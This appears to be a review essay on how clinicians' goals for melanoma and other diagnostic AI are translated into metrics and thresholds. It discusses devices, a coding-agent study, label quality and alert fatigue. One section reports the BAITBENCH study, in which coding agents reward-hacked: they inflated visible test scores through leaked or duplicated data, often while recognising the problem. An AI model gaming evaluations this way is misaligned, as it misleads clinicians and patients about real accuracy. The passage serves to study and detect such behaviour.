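The people who built or tested ADAE, MelaFind and DermaSensor all took "do not miss melanomas" to mean a sensitivity of about 95% or more. The next table shows the results for melanoma alone. The DermaSensor figures come from a separate study reported in Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection*.

| Tool | Melanomas found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of cleared lesions that were melanomas |
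|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 92 of 95 | 96.8% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| MelaFind | 112 of 114 | 98.3% | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| DermaSensor | 42 of 44 | 95.5% | 32.5% | 1.9% |

Although the tools had high sensitivities, more than 1% of the lesions each one cleared were melanomas, because doctors had already selected the lesions as suspicious. A clinic with a harm ratio of 99 has a threshold of 1%, so it should biopsy the cleared lesions too, and the tools would change none of its decisions. With a ratio of 19, the threshold is 5% and the clinic could skip those biopsies. These percentages are based on two or three missed melanomas per tool, so the true values could easily be below 1% or above 4%.

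ADAE remains a research algorithm. All 603 lesions in the PROVE-AI dataset were biopsied. They came from 435 patients, according to ISIC Archive's *PROVe-AI*. Following ADAE would have avoided biopsies of 190 harmless lesions and missed three melanomas, or about 63 biopsies avoided per missed melanoma.

MelaFind had the highest sensitivity and by far the lowest specificity. Its strict statistical target probably contributed, because proving a sensitivity of 95% with about 100 melanomas requires a threshold that misses almost none. The maker also had to show a higher specificity than the study's dermatologists, who reached 5.5%. That figure was easy to beat because the study included only lesions that those dermatologists had chosen to biopsy.

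In a second study, other doctors assessed photographs of 130 of the lesions. The 110 dermatologists among them had an average sensitivity to melanoma of 72% and an average specificity of 51%, while MelaFind had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 9%. Four dermatologists had a sensitivity of 95% or more, and their average specificity was 10%. So at similar sensitivity, MelaFind did about as well as a dermatologist who biopsies nearly everything. FDA's advisers voted 8 to 7, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. FDA approved the device in 2011 on condition that the maker study its effect on doctors' decisions.

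MelaFind is no longer on sale. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* attributes this to its low specificity, which led to unnecessary biopsies and made the device less useful. *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device*, published on the website of DermaSensor, a competitor, also cites MelaFind's narrow uses, poor fit with clinics' routines and limited coverage. Nevisense, which measures a lesion's electrical resistance, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34%, and was still on the market in 2024. Two products are too few to show how much specificity is enough, but a dermatologist has more reason to use a device that clears a third of harmless lesions than one that clears a tenth.

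In April 2026, FDA moved devices like MelaFind and Nevisense from its highest risk class to class II, which has a less demanding route to market. The new rules require a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. They set no minimum specificity, but makers must give a clinical justification for the value they report. A device that flagged every lesion would meet the sensitivity requirement, but makers must also show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it. Most of the agency's advisers had wanted more evidence first. FDA replied that it had enough evidence, partly because doctors use these devices only alongside their own examination.

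DermaSensor's specificity in its main study was also low, at 20.7%, but a positive result leads to a referral instead of a biopsy. FDA authorised it in January 2024 as a class II device for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on suspicious lesions in patients aged 40 or over. According to the summary copied by Innolitics, reviewers accepted the low specificity because they judged that finding skin cancer brings more benefit than excess referrals do harm. In one study, primary care doctors' sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% with the device. But if doctors followed every result, about four in five of the harmless lesions they tested would go to a dermatologist, which could lengthen the wait for patients with cancer.

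Neither MelaFind nor DermaSensor is meant for palms, soles or nails, so a high sensitivity on the label doesn't apply to melanomas at these sites, which doctors in the German registry study often overlooked.

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, works at a later stage. General practitioners in England refer patients with suspected skin cancer urgently, and most of DERM's benefit would come from recognising which of these patients have harmless lesions. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2024), committee papers from the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS), gives the aim as detecting benign lesions and reducing specialist appointments. A specificity of 10% would defeat that purpose, because nine in ten patients with harmless lesions would still need the appointment. If DERM works without a dermatologist,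 sensitivity matters even more than for the other tools, because a cleared lesion may never be examined again.

In August 2024, a draft of NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) recommended more research before any NHS use. The final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), made an exception only for DERM. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes this as a three-year conditional recommendation while further evidence on clinical and cost effectiveness is gathered. It also notes that DERM has a class III CE mark, the European approval for the highest-risk devices. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

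In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, Daly, the founder of Skin Analytics, says that the guidance allows DERM to work autonomously but that a dermatologist should review its assessments of patients with the two darkest skin types. The review protects these patients from a threshold that may not suit them, but it also uses the specialist time that DERM was supposed to save.

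## Letting a coding agent do the translation

The dermatologist in the invented clinic had a developer who asked about operating points, wrote a specification and chose a metric. Many clinicians have no developer, and Zhao and colleagues built their system for these clinicians. The clinician describes the task in plain language, and a coding agent does the developer's work, including choosing the metric it will use to judge its own progress.

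### From a sentence to a finished model

The agent is a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, a program that lets it edit files and run commands. It works in six stages:

1. Request: the clinician writes a sentence or two. The researchers add a short instruction to read the project's rules and set up the experiment.
2. Specification: the agent fills in a form that covers the type of task, the clinical objective, the risk preference, the input, the output the clinician wants to see, a list of metrics and one primary metric.
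3. Review: the agent checks the form against the rules and makes sure that it names a primary metric.
4. First code: the agent writes a minimal program that loads the images, trains a model and evaluates it. The evaluation then stays fixed.
5. Refinement: in each of up to 30 rounds, the agent changes the code, trains for up to 40 minutes and calculates the primary metric on the validation set. It keeps the change only if the metric improves, and otherwise returns to the previous code.
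6. Final test: the agent runs the best model on the test set once and writes a manual for the clinician.

From the fifth stage on, the agent can draw ideas from the clinician's priority, as when it proposed focal loss for the eight-diagnosis request, but it keeps a change only if the primary metric rises. The rules require it to record the other metrics without optimising them. If the primary metric is AUC, the agent will keep a change that raises AUC by 0.001 even if it lowers melanoma sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

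A clinic could still express a more complex priority in this system, because the form accepts any single number, including a composite of a sensitivity floor, a cap and net benefit. But either the agent would have to invent that metric or the clinician would have to supply it, and a clinician who could supply it would hardly need the translation.

The rules also prohibit the agent from stopping during the 30 rounds to ask whether to continue. If it finds in round 12 that 95% sensitivity leads to far more false alarms than expected, the clinician may not learn this until the end, after about 20 hours of training.

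### Rules the researchers wrote in advance

The agent did not infer everything from the request. Zhao and colleagues gave it written expert knowledge to make the translation more reliable, particularly where one error is worse than the other. The main rules for the specification were:

- Treat classification as decision-making, and detection and segmentation as assistance. Be very cautious with decision-making tasks.
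- Choose a primary metric that is consistent with the risk preference.
- Consider sensitivity, specificity and AUC for medical classification.
- Add clinically important metrics that the request does not mention.
- Do not rely on an overall average. Look at the diagnoses that are costly to miss or confuse.

The last rule already contains much of what "Priority should be given to melanoma" means. An agent that reads "not miss a single case" can also use the form's suggested entry, "prioritize sensitivity". It is reasonable to give an agent such a checklist, and a human developer might work from a similar one. But the experiments can't show how well the agent would translate a request without these rules, or a priority the researchers had not foreseen.

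The rules also do not define when a metric is consistent with a preference, which leaves the hardest step unspecified. Suppose the agent has written "prioritize sensitivity". Sensitivity as the primary metric would reward a model that flags every lesion, and AUC gives misses no extra weight. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the specificity. An agent could argue that any of these metrics follows the rule.

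The rule's instruction to make "conservative judgments" in decision-making tasks is also ambiguous. "Conservative" could describe a dermatologist who removes a doubtful mole or a model that reports melanoma only when it is nearly certain.

The rules for handling data are much clearer. They are standard precautions and require no judgement about the clinician's values. When the agent can tell which images belong to the same patient, it must keep them in the same data split. It should also avoid shrinking images so far that they lose important details, such as the tiny calcium deposits that can reveal breast cancer on a mammogram.

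### What the two melanoma requests produced

The researchers wrote both melanoma requests themselves, in the style of a clinician. The agent trained its models on dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) from the ISIC 2019 collection. The table compares the agent's first working model with the refined one on the test images.

| Request and measure | First model | Refined model |
|---|---|---|
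| "Priority should be given to melanoma": overall AUC | 0.879 | 0.915 |
| Melanoma AUC | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| Melanoma sensitivity | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| Melanoma specificity | 81.3% | 91.0% |
| "Not miss a single case": AUC | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 60.2% | 90.9% |

After refinement, the model built for the first request still misses about one melanoma in four. Refinement removed about half of the false alarms but only a fifth of the misses. The width of the confidence interval for sensitivity suggests that the test set contained about 1,300 melanomas, so the refined model found roughly 85 more of them and raised about 470 fewer false alarms.

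With a lower threshold, more of this improvement would have gone into finding melanomas. If the scores of melanomas and other lesions roughly follow bell curves of equal width, a melanoma AUC of 0.916 implies a sensitivity of 73% at the model's specificity of 91%, close to the reported 74%. At the first model's specificity of 81%, it implies a sensitivity of about 85%. A clinician who prioritizes melanoma might well prefer that operating point, and reaching it would take no further training.

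Melanoma AUC rose twice as much as overall AUC, but it started below the overall figure and ended level with it. The larger gain could mean that the agent gave melanoma priority, or only that it fixed an obvious weakness in its first model.

To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a control run with the same agent, images and 30 rounds, but with a request only for "an AI model to help diagnose skin lesions". If that model also had a melanoma sensitivity of 74%, the sentence about priority would have had no visible effect. Zhao and colleagues compare each melanoma model only with the agent's first attempt, so their results mostly show that refinement improves a basic model. The chest-drain experiment is more informative here, because its baseline had no instruction to avoid the shortcut.

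The second request produced a much larger improvement. At 80% specificity, the share of melanomas missed fell from 40% to 9%. The researchers consider this particularly meaningful because the clinician had asked that the model not miss any. But the better ranking alone explains the gain. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the two AUCs imply sensitivities of 59% and 92%, almost the same as the reported 60% and 91%. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent favoured sensitivity over specificity.

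The measure also holds the wrong error rate constant for this request. Someone who wants to miss no melanomas would set a very high sensitivity and then check how many harmless moles the model flags. On the same rough assumption, the refined model would flag about 30% of harmless moles at a sensitivity of 95%, and about 55% at a sensitivity of 99%.

By these estimates, the agent's model is about as good as the invented clinic's, which also has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity at point B. If the clinic used the agent's model at the reported point, it would find 182 of its 200 melanomas and do 1,960 unneeded biopsies. With a harm ratio of 99, the total harm is 3,742, compared with 3,930 at point B. The reported point is therefore better by the clinic's harm ratio but falls below its sensitivity floor, and the request alone doesn't establish which criterion should decide.

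The primary metric for the chest-drain task was AUC. Zhao and colleagues do not name the primary metric for either melanoma task, and readers cannot infer it from the results because all the reported measures improved. The agent records the metric's name in each project's results table, but the rules require it to keep that table out of version control, so anyone who wants to check the translation would have to ask for the table separately.

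### The wrist-fracture requests

Another request was for a tool that marks suspected fractures on children's wrist X-rays "so they are less likely to be missed". After the agent refined its model, the tool raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many fractures as before. Precision, the share of marked fractures that were real, rose from 77.4% to 81.7%, and F1 rose from 0.844 to 0.870. Recall, the share of real fractures that the tool marked, can be calculated from these figures and barely changed, going from 92.8% to 93.0%.

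The researchers then repeated the request with training data in which only about 5% of the images had boxes drawn around the fractures. The rest had only a label for the whole image. Nobody told the agent that boxes were missing, but it detected this and trained a first model on the few complete images. It then used that model to draw boxes on thousands of other images and trained again on both sets. The share of fractures found rose from 50.7% to 71.7%, while precision fell from 96.3% to 93.9%.

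Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a move towards a clinically appropriate operating point, since a missed fracture usually does more harm than a second look. But the first model found only half of the fractures, and almost everything it marked was a fracture, so the change may have happened simply because nearly all the room for improvement was in finding more.

### What the manual leaves out

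A clinician will not normally read the agent's code, so the manual may be the only place to learn how the model weighs its errors. Under the rules, the manual must cover the clinical question, how to run the model, its test performance, and its limitations and intended use. It does not have to justify the threshold, and the rules do not require anyone to check a justification against the risk preference in the specification.

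A wrong justification could therefore go unnoticed. Suppose a pneumothorax model has a default threshold with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 84%, and the reason given in its manual is that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm. This sensible-sounding reason actually supports a lower threshold, because the default misses 40 of every 100 collapsed lungs.

Workload could be a good reason for this threshold. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, the model finds 12 of them and raises 157 false alarms. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and a busy department might decide that it can't handle them. But a clinician who remembers only the manual's explanation will assume that the threshold protects against misses.

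### What the clinician can still change

Zhao and colleagues want the clinician to keep control of the goal and any trade-offs, and the agent to question requests when necessary. In one example, a clinician asked for a model that sorts lesions into several diagnoses. The agent proposed a second model only for telling melanoma from nevus, because confusing those two is the most dangerous mistake.

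The suggestion is sensible, but it changes the task by adding a restriction that the clinician's original request did not have. The researchers trained and tested the melanoma-versus-nevus model only on images of those two diagnoses. It has no category for a basal cell carcinoma or a harmless keratosis, so someone has to rule these out before using it.

Clinicians probably played a small part in specifying the melanoma models. The agent parsed each request and set up the experiment "without further manual intervention". Since the researchers had written the requests, no clinician with a real clinic in mind had to check that the specification was right.

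Zhao and colleagues call for external validation, tests at several centres and prospective studies before clinicians rely on the system. Such studies would show how well the finished models work in other hospitals. To learn whether clinicians notice a wrong primary metric, the researchers would also have to ask them to review the specification.

### Who fixes the objective in other systems

Other agent systems for medical AI avoid the translation problem or leave it to someone else. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMID, a group of agents that plans and runs experiments on medical images. Each task comes with its own validation protocol, so whoever defines the task has chosen how to measure success before the agents start. Good results on such tasks show that agents can pursue a given objective but are no evidence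 that they can derive one from a clinician's sentence.

At the other extreme, the agent also chooses the question. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses grounded in medical evidence, rather than starting from a clinician's priority. Zhao and colleagues contrast their own system with this approach because their agent is not supposed to define success on its own.

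CliMB, a tool for clinicians who do research, comes closer to what a clinic might want. It guides the user through a whole project in one conversation, from exploring the data to interpreting the model, without programming. A dashboard shows the project's progress and the changes to the data, so a user who recognises a bad objective can correct it along the way.

Repeated expert review can catch some mistakes that a single conversation would miss. *Human AI Co Design Refines Clinical Prediction Models*, an article about a 2026 study, describes HACHI, a framework in which an AI system searches clinical notes for useful concepts and clinical experts review the results several times. The researchers used it to predict brain injury in children and kidney injury after surgery. The reviews exposed imprecise definitions, differences between hospitals, and data leakage, meaning the model had access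 to information it would not have in real use.

HACHI offers some evidence that experts can find translation errors, such as imprecise definitions, by looking at what the agent built. But definitions of clinical concepts are easier for them to judge than a choice between AUC and net benefit. A doctor who can see that a definition of kidney injury is too broad may still not know that AUC ignores the clinic's harm ratio.

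### How far the translation can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues make inconsistent claims about the parsing step, in which the agent turns the request into a specification. They write that the agent "can reliably translate" requests such as "do not miss melanomas" into metrics, losses and training strategies, but they also call this reliability a key assumption and ask for further benchmarking. The experiments support the more careful claim.

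They also say that the system is most likely to work when the request corresponds to well-known techniques, and may do much worse when the solution depends on an institution's undocumented practices. Most clinics have never written down their harm ratio, the number of unneeded biopsies they would accept to find one more melanoma, so by this account an agent will lack it.

The published results also don't show how much the translation varies from run to run. Language models can give different answers to the same input. The researchers left the agent's settings at their defaults, did not control its randomness, and note that the exact sequence of code changes may not be reproducible. They appear to report only one development run for each task. The very small p-values (below 0.0001 for the melanoma results) come from resampling the test images, so they measure how much the results depend on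 which patients were in the test set. They don't account for the possibility that a second run of the agent might choose a different primary metric.

The two fracture experiments hint at how much two runs can differ even when they begin with identical words. Each had 3,932 test images. On a measure that rewards accurately placed boxes, the refined model from the first experiment scored 0.511, after training on boxes for 8,885 images. The model from the second scored 0.546 before refinement and 0.636 after it, although it started with boxes for only about 425 images. More boxes should have helped. Perhaps the agent began with a weaker detector in the first experiment, or perhaps the two evaluation programs, which it wrote separately, scored boxes differently. The training data differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it is a reason not to assume that the same sentence leads to the same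 objective.

No public benchmark seems to test whether agents turn a clinician's request into the right objective. No study appears to have given an agent the same medical request many times and compared the metrics it chose. Both would take fairly little compute, because the agent fills in the specification before any training begins, and that step uses no GPU-hours. A full course of 30 rounds takes 40 GPU-hours.

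A simple version could use the two melanoma requests. If an agent chooses an unsuitable primary metric in one run out of ten, the problem has only a 10% chance of appearing in a single run, but a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 runs. Researchers could reword the request without changing its meaning, for example from "do not miss a single case" to "overlooking a melanoma would be a disaster", and see whether the metric changes. They could also change the meaning while keeping most of the words, by adding that the clinic can do only 30 biopsies a week.

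Besides checking that runs agree, the researchers would need to know what the clinicians wanted, since an agent could choose AUC every time. They could ask each clinician to choose between pairs of operating points, as the invented clinic's developer did, and check whether the agent's metric ranks the chosen point higher in each pair. Passing this test for many clinicians would show that an agent can translate their priorities. For now, a clinic that uses an agent should first work out its own harm ratio and limits, then give them to the agent as numbers.

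## Ways the translation goes wrong and how they show

Even with the right harm ratio and limits, a project can mistranslate the clinician's priority into a technical objective that the model can meet without serving that priority. The specification's numbers refer to melanomas and biopsies, but the labels may not match the disease, and the clinic may have limits that nobody wrote down. Reported results can look good despite these errors, so clinics and developers need to know what signs to look for.

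### Labels that stand in for the disease

In most datasets, "melanoma" means that a pathologist diagnosed a biopsied lesion as melanoma. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, tested how reliable such labels are. Eight expert pathologists independently classified slides of 792 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas in situ. One pathologist diagnosed melanoma in situ in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%, so the number of melanomas in a dataset can depend heavily on who read the slides.

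The panel also disagreed with the hospitals' labels for 118 lesions (14.9%). The hospitals had labelled just under 300 lesions as melanoma, and the panel decided that 41 of these (about 14%) were moles or something else. A model that agreed with the panel on every lesion would therefore have a sensitivity of only about 86% against the hospital labels, below the invented clinic's 95% floor. To pass, it would have to learn the labelling habits of the pathologists who labelled the test set. The panel could be wrong too, because its members had no access to the special stains that pathologists often use for difficult cases.

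Even if pathologists agreed, some of the melanomas might be harmless. Undark's *Are We Screening Too Much for Skin Cancer?* (2021) describes an argument by Adamson, Welch and Mazer that doctors overdiagnose melanoma. US diagnoses have risen sixfold since the mid-1970s, while deaths stayed flat for decades. Ultraviolet exposure roughly doubles the risk of melanoma, so Adamson argues that more sunbathing cannot explain a sixfold rise. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 67% to 76% of Australian melanomas in situ are overdiagnosed, and a study of 1,491 lesions in which reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 33% of cases and downgraded 72.1% of those to benign.

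Critics question how much of the rise overdiagnosis explains. Weinstock, a dermatologist whom Undark interviewed, accepts that some overdiagnosis occurs but thinks reducing deaths justifies it. Van Niekerk, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands*, note that Dutch rates were already rising before early detection entered clinical practice. The two subtypes most closely linked to sunlight increased by almost 5% a year, but nodular melanoma, a type that forms a raised lump, increased by only 1.5%. Because they would expect overdiagnosis to increase all subtypes, they conclude that it exists but is less common than reviews suggest. However, nodular melanomas tend to grow quickly, so few of them are the slow lesions that overdiagnosis adds, which weakens this inference. Reinhart, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and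 mortality trends of primary cutaneous melanoma*, found that recent increases in a Minnesota county differed by age and sex. Overdiagnosis alone would not easily explain those differences, but they could neither confirm nor rule out overdiagnosis.

This dispute can change the clinic's operating point. Suppose half of its melanomas are in situ and 70% of those would never cause harm. Finding an average melanoma is then worth 35% less. If the dermatologist chose a harm ratio of 99 on the assumption that every melanoma is dangerous, the corrected ratio is 64, just below the exchange rate of 65 between points A and B, so the clinic should choose A. If only 40% of the in situ melanomas are harmless, the ratio is 79 and the clinic should stay at B.

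Developers often can't separate melanoma in situ from invasive melanoma, which is more dangerous. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, which describes the data for the 2020 ISIC challenge, gives both the same label. With such labels, a model that finds all of 100 in situ melanomas and 90 of 100 invasive ones has a sensitivity of 95%, which hides its lower sensitivity of 90% for invasive melanoma.

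Lesions that nobody biopsied have no pathologist's label. According to *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*, biopsies confirmed the diagnosis for only 53% of the images in HAM10000, a widely used collection. Contributors to the 2020 ISIC data could label an unbiopsied lesion benign if experts agreed or if it showed no malignant change for at least six months. *The SLICE-3D dataset*, which describes the 400,000 images behind the 2024 challenge, reports that most of the lesions labeled benign never had a biopsy and that the researchers assumed they were benign.

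A melanoma that a doctor overlooked may be labelled benign, and training will then penalise the model for flagging it. Suppose the invented clinic's doctors overlooked 20 melanomas besides the 200 they found. A model that flags 190 of the 200 and none of the 20 has a measured sensitivity of 95% but a true one of 86%. Testing only on biopsied lesions, as in the PROVE-AI study, does not solve this. Its researchers looked for biopsied lesions that dermatologists had not enrolled, but that check can't find melanomas that nobody biopsied.

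Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) described a more general case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. A commercial algorithm chose patients for extra care using predicted health costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though it predicted costs well.

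A clinic can tell that the target is wrong if, over the years, it finds many more melanomas but no fewer thick ones. An earlier sign is that the model's apparent errors are mostly on lesions that pathologists disagree about. A second pathologist probably helps. In the German study, one hospital required two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis, and the panel disagreed with 5.7% of its labels, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital also used special stains routinely, so the second pathologist may not explain the whole difference. Haggenmüller and colleagues warn that pathologists are scarce, so a clinic might reserve second readings for in situ and thin melanomas. For lesions without a biopsy, the clinic can compare the label with later photographs and cancer records.

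### A good average over a weak subgroup

Nodular melanomas made up 7% of invasive melanomas in the Minnesota study. Patients with this type had about three times the risk of dying from melanoma, after adjustment for thickness, age and other factors. If 14 of the invented clinic's 200 melanomas are nodular, a model can miss seven of them and three other melanomas and still have a sensitivity of 95%. Even a model that found all 14 could have a true miss rate of up to 19% for this type, at 95% confidence.

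Melanomas without pigment pose a similar problem, because they lack the dark colour that a model may have learned to associate with melanoma. Studies of image models rarely seem to report sensitivity separately for nodular or unpigmented melanomas. The German dataset cannot provide this figure for unpigmented melanomas, because the hospitals enrolled only pigmented lesions.

The evidence on skin tone is better. Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology models on Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the models did worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases, and that additional training on selected images reduced the gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled results from several studies and found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

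This difference can greatly affect how many melanomas a model misses. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.94 on lighter skin and 0.87 on darker skin, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. At a specificity of 70% in both groups, its sensitivity is about 95% on lighter skin and 86% on darker skin, so it misses almost three times as many per hundred melanomas on darker skin. Melanoma is less common in people with darker skin, so these misses hardly affect the overall figure.

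Developers often lack the data to check how well a model works across skin tones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a review of datasets in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. These labels usually follow the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* describes as a doubtful measure of skin tone. In the German dataset, only 16 of 792 lesions came from patients recorded as type IV or darker. Two of those 16 were melanomas, which is too few to estimate a model's sensitivity for these patients.

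Some groups may be missing from the data altogether. The best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC challenge had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar images but 58.8% on a more varied set, and had particular trouble with diagnoses absent from its training data.

A sign of this problem is that the missed melanomas resemble each other. Most may be pink, for example, or come from the same part of the body. The specification should list misses of nodular melanomas, unpigmented melanomas and melanomas on darker skin as errors to report separately, each with a confidence interval. Showing a miss rate below 10% for nodular melanoma requires 29 cases. Collecting that many takes about 400 invasive melanomas, so a single clinic will usually need data from others. Until it has enough data, it should send these lesions to a dermatologist whatever the model's score.

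### The luckiest of thirty candidates

Developers who compare many candidates on the same validation set tend to choose one whose score is too high by chance. Suppose 30 candidates each have a true sensitivity of 95%, and each is measured on about 475 melanomas, which gives a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, 2.04 standard errors too high, or about 97%. The chosen model would appear to miss 3% of melanomas, although it really misses 5%.

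Chance affects measured sensitivity more when the validation set has fewer melanomas. A model with a true sensitivity of 93% has a 17% chance of finding at least 190 of 200 validation melanomas and so appearing to meet the clinic's 95% floor. If a developer tries 30 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%, and the highest measured sensitivity among them would average nearly 97%.

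The inflation is usually smaller because candidates tested on the same images make many of the same errors. If the correlation between their scores' random errors is 0.75, the inflation is half as large. Part of the winner's lead is also real if the candidates differ in quality.

*AIRA_2* (2026) describes this problem in agents that compete in past machine learning contests. In earlier experiments, choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This probably overstates the effect of over-selection, because a submission chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test set. *AIRA_2* also attributes the problem to random variation in how the data are split, which lets weaker solutions survive when the split happens to favour them.

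The same selection can happen across a research community. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* reports more than 79,000 submissions to the 2024 ISIC challenge. With that many submissions, even a large public dataset can become unreliable for choosing between models.

A typical symptom is a test score about two standard errors below the validation score. A single final run on unused images, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, gives an unbiased estimate but does not correct a poor choice made earlier. A developer can improve the choice by searching on one half of the validation patients and choosing among the best few candidates on the other half, or by retraining those candidates from several random starting points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates, as a further check, whether an agent's final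 strategy can be compressed into a short description. A short description has little room for details that suit only particular validation images.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Over-selection needs only luck and repetition, but a coding agent can also find a way to raise the score that has nothing to do with recognising the disease. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, studied this with three artificial prediction tasks based on tables of numbers. Each task had an optional shortcut that raised the score on a visible test set but failed on a hidden one:

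- Shared sources: the same users or devices appeared in the training and visible test data, so an agent could look up earlier values instead of predicting new ones.
- Near-duplicates: the visible test examples had near copies in the training data, with the same answers.
- No signal: the labels were coin flips, so any lasting gain had to come from fitting the visible answers.

Two language models judged the final solutions from seven agents. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent had inflated its score in a way that did not carry over to new data. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% where there was no signal. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the combination that Zhao and colleagues used, had the highest overall rate, at 76.1%.

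Warning the agents against such shortcuts reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking them to assess the validity of each experiment made no clear difference, although most agents' transcripts usually showed that they had recognised the problem.

"Reward hacking" is a debatable term for some of these runs. In half of them, the researchers told the agent to optimise the visible score without mentioning validity, and looking up a known user does that. But a clinic would have the same problem whether the agent cheated or followed its instructions too literally. The percentages may not apply to newer agents, or to image models, since the tasks used tables.

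Clinical model development has several of the conditions that led to shortcuts. Patients return with the same moles, and clinics often take several photographs of one lesion, which creates shared sources and near-duplicates. Melanomas are rare, so datasets can be small. Prasad and colleagues found more hacking in small datasets (70.7% of runs with 100 examples versus 47.9% with 100,000), although this pattern did not hold for shared sources. An agent may also work unattended for hours to improve a single score and be able to read the validation labels.

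Suppose the training set contains other photographs of 100 of the clinic's 200 validation melanomas. A model that has memorized those 100 and detects 90 of the other 100 has a measured sensitivity of 95%, but it will detect only 90% of melanomas in new patients.

Zhao and colleagues' rules on data splits and a fixed evaluation remove some of these opportunities. But the agent writes the evaluation program itself, and it can't keep a patient's images in the same split if the dataset doesn't identify patients.

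A sudden jump in the score after a change with no medical rationale is a warning sign, as is a validation score far above the test score. Among classification runs in *BAITBENCH*, the median gap between visible and hidden accuracy was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.5 points for the rest. *SpecBench* (2026) makes the same comparison for large software projects, using one set of tests the agent can see and another it can't. In a clinic, someone other than the agent should split the data by patient, search for near-duplicates and keep the final labels where the agent can't read them.

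### Limits that nobody wrote down

A model can also meet the whole specification and still fail because the clinic never mentioned a limit, such as its biopsy capacity. Suppose the invented clinic photographs 10,000 lesions a year and can do only 30 biopsies a week. Point B, the more sensitive threshold, requires about 60 a week. If the clinic takes flagged patients in order of arrival, it biopsies only half of them and finds about 95 melanomas a year. At point A, it would do 22 biopsies a week and find 160. The clinic therefore finds fewer melanomas at point B, unless it sees the patients with the highest scores first.

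Clinicians' tolerance for false alarms is harder to measure. At point B, about 94% of flagged lesions are harmless. If clinicians respond by dismissing more than 16% of the flagged melanomas, they will catch fewer melanomas at B than they would by acting on every flag at A.

Studies from other parts of medicine suggest that staff could start to ignore alerts that are frequent or often false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off because so many were false. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10.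 The study was cross-sectional and partly self-reported, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused these differences.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings. These figures are easy to misread because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, a clinician may override an alert for good reasons, for example when it repeats an earlier one. A clinic therefore has to look at which alerts its doctors override and what happens to those patients.

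False alarms can do harm even without alert fatigue. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts temporarily. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that modelling this practice lowered the AUC of one warning system to 0.53, little better than chance. The researchers think that muting after early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts for patients who developed sepsis. A skin clinic could have a similar problem if a benign biopsy result made doctors less likely to act on a later flag for the same patient.

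Most of this evidence concerns alarms that interrupt busy hospital staff. A dermatologist looking at one flagged lesion at a time may react differently, although MelaFind's low specificity also made doctors less willing to use it.

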